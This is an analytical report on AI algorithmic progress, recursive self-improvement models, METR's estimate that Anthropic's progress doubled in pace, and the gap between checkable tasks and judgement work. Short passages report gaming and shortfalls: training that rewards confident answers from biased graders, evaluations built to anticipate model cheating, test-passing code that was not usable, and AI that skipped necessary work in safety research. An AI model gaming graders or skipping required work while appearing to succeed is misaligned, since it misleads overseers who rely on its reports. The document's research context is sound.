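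Researchers usually express an improvement in algorithms as the compute it saves. If the old method needs C operations to reach a certain prediction error and the new method needs C/f, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of f. For example, a method that needs 10²¹ operations to reach an error that used to take 10²² has a gain of 10.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Over the whole period, the estimated gain was about 22,000-fold.

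Later estimates are similar or higher. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of about 6-fold a year for newer models.

The effects of algorithms and compute are hard to separate in the historical record because newer models usually had both better algorithms and more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an argument that correcting for this could make the 22,000-fold gain about ten times smaller. The paper also investigates where the gain came from.

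### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern network, changed one part at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the modern parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so the total reduction was a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 predicted by multiplying them together. Even after adding improvements taken from other research, they could explain a gain of less than a factor of 100 at small scale.

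They then compared LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. LSTMs were the usual networks for language before 2017, and transformers, which replaced them, are the basis of today's language models. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly high error, but 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower error, which takes more compute. If this trend is extended to the compute of leading models in 2023, the switch to an early form of transformer was worth a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between the size of the network and the amount of text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in the Chinchilla paper, was worth another 3.7. Together these two changes give a factor of about 1,300 out of the total of 3,360 that the researchers could reconstruct, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else.

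A gain can grow with scale like this when the new method has a steeper scaling law. Suppose avoidable error falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger than a. For a developer who spends C on the new method, the gain is then

f ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 1.25 times a, f grows as C^0.25. A developer who adopts the new method and then quadruples compute every year will see the gain rise by 41% a year without discovering anything more. The gain will stop rising if compute stops growing.

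These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, while Chinchilla had 70 billion. The results also don't explain the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000, and they cover only training on text, not the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since. Genewein and colleagues attribute algorithmic progress mostly to many small changes. But if Gundlach and colleagues are even partly right, a shortage of compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and AI researchers could not fully make up for it with more ideas.

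### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for runaway progress in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

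Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a better designer speeds up progress only if the difficulty of finding the next design does not grow by a larger factor than the designer's ability. Good also considered only a machine that surpasses everyone, but the feedback can start earlier, when AI does only part of the work.

People now call this feedback recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that some apply the term to any use of AI to improve AI, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without people. The paper instead examines whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same.

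### When growth speeds up, holds steady or fades

A simple model shows what this depends on. Let A be the level of algorithms, measured by the compute they save, and R the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c·R/A^β

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of A makes the next one take v = 2^β times as much research. Suppose that each doubling also improves AI enough to multiply research effort by u, while the human staff and the chips stay the same. The time to double A then changes by a fixed factor at every step:

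next doubling time = last doubling time × v/u

Progress speeds up if u is greater than v, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if u is smaller. The table gives times in years and assumes that each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before (v = 2) and that the first takes one year.

| Effort multiplied per doubling (u) | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
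|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 2 | 16 | 512 | 1,023 |
| 1.6 | 1.25 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 4.5 |

In the second row, AI makes research enormously more productive, but progress still fades. In the last row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into five years. No real process could do that, so u would have to fall or v would have to rise at some point.

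*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and below 1 its effect dies away. The threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of ability. A developer could pass it before progress looks unusually fast, or progress very quickly for other reasons without passing it.

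#### Ideas that get harder to find

Bloom and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that v is greater than 1. They divided each industry's rate of progress by its number of researchers and found that progress per researcher had fallen almost everywhere they looked, including crop yields, medicine and computer chips. For the American economy as a whole, it halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

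The 18-fold rise in the research needed to double chip density sounds like strong evidence that AI progress will fade. But it built up between 1971 and 2014, during which density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling was therefore only about 15% harder than the one before:

18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15

Ideas get harder to find, but that does not settle whether progress can stay exponential. If research on algorithms gets harder at the same rate as research on chips, AI would need to add only 15% to research effort each time algorithmic efficiency doubles to keep progress exponential. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites studies of software and AI which found that past progress was not self-sustaining, although they mostly cover years when AI did little of the research.

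The paper also makes a rough estimate of the feedback today. It calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' reports suggest that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, AI would have to make research about 7 times as productive every year, and it has managed about 3.3 times:

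1.15¹⁴ ≈ 7.1 and 1.09¹⁴ ≈ 3.3

Based on these figures, the feedback is too weak for runaway growth. But the 9% figure seems to be rising, and two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose". Their estimate also predates METR's published findings from inside a leading AI company.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to its internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In that time, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

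METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the results.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
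| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same range and the same lower figure for all developers. The Associated Press quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

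METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its models' earlier scores, which would make the later growth look too fast, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Much of the evidence for a lasting speed-up comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

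OpenAI's released models show no comparable change. On Epoch AI's index, they gained 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Both rates are a little under 15 points a year. This is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace, but it doesn't refute METR's estimate, because the scores are uncertain by several points and OpenAI has stronger models that it hasn't released.

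#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls that guess very uncertain. At 80%, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

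Chan and Huamani report that METR found AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the main parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic, however, described signs that it might do so soon. According to Lorica, METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year.

The estimate covers tasks that have clear instructions and that a program or a language model can grade. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturated, which makes growth harder to measure. The earlier pace may have been unusually slow, since the comparison period begins six months before the first reasoning models came out.

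Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

#### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

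Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival could learn a lot from figures showing which methods worked. But the missing estimates of algorithmic progress are among the data that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies to publish, because nobody can work out how strong the feedback is without them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement.

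METR had some independence. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises the redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety work and making models more capable.

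Anthropic's public estimate had been lower. In August it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version of the same report, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said that a figure above 2 was plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A reader of the public version would probably have assumed a much lower figure.

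The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

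### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that their effective labour has grown about tenfold. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has four steps, and each relies on a separate assumption.

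1. The overall pace has doubled, and AI is the main reason. Cotra takes this from METR's report.
2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms, so their growth rates add. Training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must supply all the extra growth. Cotra puts the necessary speed-up in algorithms at about 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
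3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. She assumes that they matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). If compute for experiments has not sped up, labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months of it, researchers need still more labour to keep up the new pace, and Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

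The range in the second step follows from how much of past growth came from algorithms. If their share was w, and the overall pace is now p times the old one, algorithms must be improving

1 + (p − 1)/w

times as fast as before. For a doubled pace, this gives 3 if algorithms supplied half the growth and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds.

The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate. The table assumes that algorithms accounted for half of past growth and that AI caused the whole speed-up, and it stops before Cotra's fourth step.

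| Overall pace | Pace of algorithms | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 21 times |

So the tenfold figure could be several times too high, or too low by a factor of two, and still be consistent with everything METR published. The square in the third step matters just as much. If labour counted for two-thirds of the research process instead of half, a threefold speed-up in algorithms would take about 5 times the labour instead of 9.

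Cotra notes that her estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report informally, that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This is only weak support, because people can't directly observe how long the same work would have taken without AI. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge 8 times as much code a day as before AI. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive. The gain in research can be much smaller than the increase in code because people write the most valuable code first.

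Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. This is more than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people usually cannot finish in a day what one person does in ten. They have to divide the work and explain it to one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such a gain by hiring any number of people.

She also warns that if the speed-up compounds, simply extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound depends on u and v in the model above, and one doubling of the pace does not determine either.

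### Shorter timelines and runaway growth

Tom Davidson published one of the early formal models of this feedback in 2023. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had thought. He takes it as only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

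His reason is that the feedback has three links, and the report is informative mainly about one of them.

- More capable AI does more research labour. A moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour, so this link is much stronger than Davidson had believed.
- More labour adds to total research effort, which also includes experiments. This link is somewhat stronger than he had believed, since labour has sped up progress without faster growth in compute.
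- More research effort produces more capable AI. Part of the recent speed-up may have come from improvements being easier to find than before, as with reinforcement learning, so this link also looks a little stronger.

The speed-up gives the argument some support even if AI did not cause it. If AI added little labour, the same researchers must have found more improvements than expected, so the last link in the argument is stronger. But this would be weaker evidence of runaway growth than a speed-up caused by AI, because reinforcement learning may have been an unusually rich source of improvements that will run out.

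Davidson concludes that runaway growth "still could go either way." He also thinks automating AI research would make progress 2 to 3 times as fast, even if progress did not keep accelerating after that.

### Compute for experiments

The most serious objection to runaway growth is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take compute. A promising change to a small network may fail in a large one, so a developer has to run large experiments before using it. AI can write the code for a thousand experiments overnight, but it cannot run them all if there are only enough chips for ten. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest the problem is worse, because the most valuable improvements may hardly be visible in small tests.

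How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. AI could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, and find mistakes before a run begins. The generalised means that Fourati applied to test scores describe the possible degrees of substitution well. Let the rate of discovery be M(p), the generalised mean of labour and experimental compute with exponent p, and keep compute fixed at 1. At p = 0 this is the square-root rule that Cotra used, and lower values of p make it harder for labour to replace compute.

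| Labour multiplied by | Pace of discovery, p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 3.3 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 3.8 times | 1.998 times |
| No limit | No limit | 4 times | 2 times |

The three columns are fairly close together at ten times the labour but differ enormously at a thousand times, and METR's estimate is too uncertain to choose between them at ten times. This is why Davidson thinks the report rules out only the strongest version of the objection, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. He thinks it is more plausible that the shortage of compute will start to matter later. METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight is evidence against this happening in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details behind the finding.

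A ceiling on the pace of discovery would prevent runaway growth, but human-level AI could still arrive much sooner. In the middle column, algorithms can never improve more than four times as fast as before. If better algorithms supplied half of past progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress could be up to 2.5 times as fast, enough to make five years of progress in two. Developers would also need more and more compute for experiments to keep up that pace as improvements get harder to find.

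## Whether success on checkable tasks carries over to judgement and paid work

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace covers only checkable tasks, where a program or a language model can quickly grade whether the work succeeded. METR's time horizons and the new proofs in mathematics are also limited to checkable tasks. Much paid work has no quick automatic test. A manager who hires the wrong person may not find out for a year, and two good editors can disagree about whether a chapter works.

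If skill at checkable tasks does not carry over to judgement and paid work, measured growth overstates AI's progress towards human level. That would weaken both the case for continued growth and the claim that human-level AI already exists, and people who expect a plateau could say more specifically where it would occur. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, even though the chart measures software engineering.

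### Why training favours checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt a model makes. Tests can grade thousands of attempts at a programming problem within minutes, but the choice of a new research direction may take months to prove right or wrong.

Developers can still have people, or another model, grade work that no program can check. These grades contain two kinds of error, which have very different effects. The first kind is random. If a grader picks the better of two answers 75% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 9 grades is right about 95% of the time. If the grader is right only 55% of the time, it takes about 270 grades to be as reliable. Random error therefore makes training slower and more expensive but doesn't stop it.

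Bias in grading, unlike random error, does not average out. If graders consistently prefer confident, well-organised answers, more training makes answers more confident and better organised, whether or not they are right. The gap between performance on checkable tasks and on other work could therefore be temporary or lasting, depending partly on whether random error or bias dominates.

### METR's judgement tasks

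In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Designing an evaluation requires deciding which ability is worth measuring and foreseeing how a model might cheat.

The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR also rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both findings can be true if the bar was lower than what METR needs for its own work.

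In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task resembles LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), one of the benchmarks METR (2026) used to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. LMCA contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Answers to such a task can only be checked against other people's judgement, so a low-scoring model may be reasoning badly or may just disagree with the people who set the standard.

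METR had also seen poor judgement in earlier tests. It reported that when it gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model chose the wrong measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. The same model had solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve.

Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. METR has only a few judgement tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Faisal reports that Matt Putz of METR called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

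### When people grade the code

Even in programming, a solution can pass every test and still be poor work. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In a small study from August 2025, an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use. The code that passed had too little documentation, too few tests of its own, or poor style. A person would have needed an average of about 26 minutes to fix it, roughly a third of the time needed to do the whole task by hand.

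In a larger study that METR published in March 2026, maintainers of several software projects reviewed AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. The share they accepted also seemed to rise more slowly with newer models than the test scores did, though METR was less certain of this. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the study doesn't show how large the difference is now.

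These results concern a fairly easy kind of judgement, because the maintainers knew what good code looks like and could explain what was wrong. Developers could train models on those explanations. It would be harder to train models to make decisions whose quality nobody can assess until much later.

### Benchmarks of office and freelance work

OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra, which the AGI Society collects, vary widely between mathematics and other work.

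| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long tasks from many professions | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical jobs by typing commands to a computer | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business processes across several applications | 41.4% |

Astra's scores don't depend only on whether the work can be checked. Terminal-Bench uses automatic tests to decide whether the job is done, yet Astra does slightly worse on it than on Agents' Last Exam. Scores also depend on how hard the designers of each benchmark choose to make it, so 97.6% on a mathematics benchmark and 41.4% on an office-work benchmark don't show how much better Astra is at mathematics than at office work.

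Some of the difference comes from weak perception. In January, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A program can easily check whether an agent clicked the right button, but models do badly on these tasks because they misread the screen. That problem may have a different solution from poor judgement.

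#### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two other benchmarks have people grade models on paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, has 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. They rated GPT-5's work as good as the expert's or better about 39% of the time. The figure rose to 71% for GPT-5.2 in December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

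The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The agents tested are now several generations old, so the figure is useful mainly for comparison with GDPval.

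In results about a month apart, the best systems got 48% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. People graded both, so a lack of automatic checking cannot explain the difference. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer, taking a person about 29 hours on average compared with 7 for GDPval, and often required video, sound or three-dimensional models. In GDPval, the model also gets all the instructions and files at the start and has to produce one finished product, while an employee usually has to find out what the client wants.

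AI has improved rapidly on GDPval, where people have to judge the work, and this is evidence against the idea that AI improves only where a program can check the answer. Some of the gains may come from training aimed at documents and spreadsheets, but that would still mean training can improve work that people have to judge.

### Staff tasks at OpenAI and Google

Records of what employees ask agents to do are closer to paid work than any benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's research staff use coding agents. An automatic classifier reviewed tasks whose outcome was clear and estimated how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours. High-level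 planning remained a very small part of the agents' work.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, gave newer figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Engineers can test whether inference code works and how fast it runs, so this weakness, too, was not clearly one of judgement.

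OpenAI also acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by using data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He estimated about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also found that the gap was widening, and Faisal reports that it had roughly tripled since June.

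#### Three reasons for the gap

A 33-fold gap sounds like proof that AI is much weaker in practice, but three differences in measurement may account for much of it.

Some staff tasks may be impossible for anyone, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind the task is wrong. Naam considers this objection himself. It has an especially large effect at 80%. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones:

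0.80/0.85 ≈ 0.94

Allowing for impossible tasks in this way shortens GPT-5's 80% time horizon from 25 minutes to about 4.5, but its 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to 88. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% time horizon.

The times may also reflect different levels of familiarity with the code. METR times newcomers to a project, who can take about ten times as long as people who know it. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code, this difference alone could explain most of the gap.

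Finally, once agents handle the easy two-hour tasks reliably, researchers may start giving them harder ones that take just as long, so the success rate for two-hour tasks can stay flat while the agents improve. This could make the gap seem to widen. A fixed set of tasks would avoid the problem.

METR's longer figures are still not a good guide to office work. Employers have to deal with missing files and unclear requests, and an agent that fails because of them has still failed. But the size of Naam's gap is poor evidence that agents lack judgement in particular. The trend in the gap is more informative, because a constant difference in how people measure tasks would not make the gap grow, but it covers only a few months so far.

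### Software rewrites and productivity studies

The largest jobs that AI completed in 2026 were easy to check. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript tool Bun, reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that Claude had translated about 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun. GitHub used agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the engineer who did most of the work estimated it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

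Rewriting an existing program suits AI because the old program already shows most of what the new one should do. Engineers can run both on the same input and compare the results. The rewrites show that a project can be very large without needing much new judgement. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers* describes trials on other easily verified software projects, in which AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. When the researcher who ran these trials had AI try to automate safety research, it skipped necessary work and made bad decisions. It partly made up for this through persistence, since it could get through weeks of low-value work.

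Productivity studies measure people and AI working together, so the person can supply judgement that the AI lacks. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well and could use AI on a randomly chosen subset. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR ran the experiment again with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. Tools are now much better, so neither trial measures the current effect, but the first is still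 a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

Gains for a whole job also depend on the part that AI cannot do. If AI does a fraction s of the work k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

If 20% of the work still needs a person, the job can go at most 5 times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

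### A delay or a lasting limit

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify, and that critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He sees verifiability as a matter of degree. He thinks the usual training methods still work on less verifiable tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but still expects four more years of present trends to make AI superhuman at many tasks that are hard to verify.

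Todd adds that a more efficient learning algorithm could close the gap much sooner, perhaps in a year, and that finding one is itself probably a checkable task. This is plausible if an algorithm that learns efficiently in mathematics also does so elsewhere. If it doesn't, researchers would have to test each new algorithm on work that depends on judgement, where they would again have to rely on slow and unreliable grading.

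The opposing view is that training on checkable tasks has a lasting limit. Models would learn whatever tests and graders reward, leaving the errors that graders miss. More compute would not remove those errors, because the training signal lacks the information needed to correct them. People learn judgement from slow and ambiguous feedback, so the limit would apply to this training method rather than to machines in general.

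The strongest version of this view, that AI hardly improves at judgement, is hard to defend because models have improved on METR's evaluation-design task, GDPval and OpenAI's staff tasks. A weaker version, that judgement improves but more slowly, fits the evidence about as well as Todd's view does.

Measurements over the next two years could show which of these possibilities is right. Suppose the time horizon for checkable tasks is 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, while the horizon for tasks that need judgement is 30 minutes. The 30-minute figure is only an illustration, chosen because it puts judgement about two years behind.

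| Growth on judgement tasks | Time horizon after two years | Ratio of checkable to judgement | How far judgement trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 51 hours | 80 | 23 months |
| Doubles every 7.2 months | 5 hours | 800 | 35 months |
| No growth | 30 minutes | 8,000 | 47 months |

If the gap is a simple delay, the ratio stays the same and judgement remains 23 months behind. If judgement improves exponentially but more slowly, the ratio rises tenfold in two years, even though AI still gets much better at judgement. After one year, the first two rows would differ by a factor of about 3, which a test with only a few tasks could easily miss.

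Researchers would need to give successive models the same private tasks and have the same kind of expert grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. The experts should also grade human answers to those tasks, so that an impossible or badly written task lowers both scores. To test research taste, models and scientists could each rank a list of proposed experiments before anyone runs them. The experiments' results would eventually show who had chosen better, without anyone having to grade the choices.
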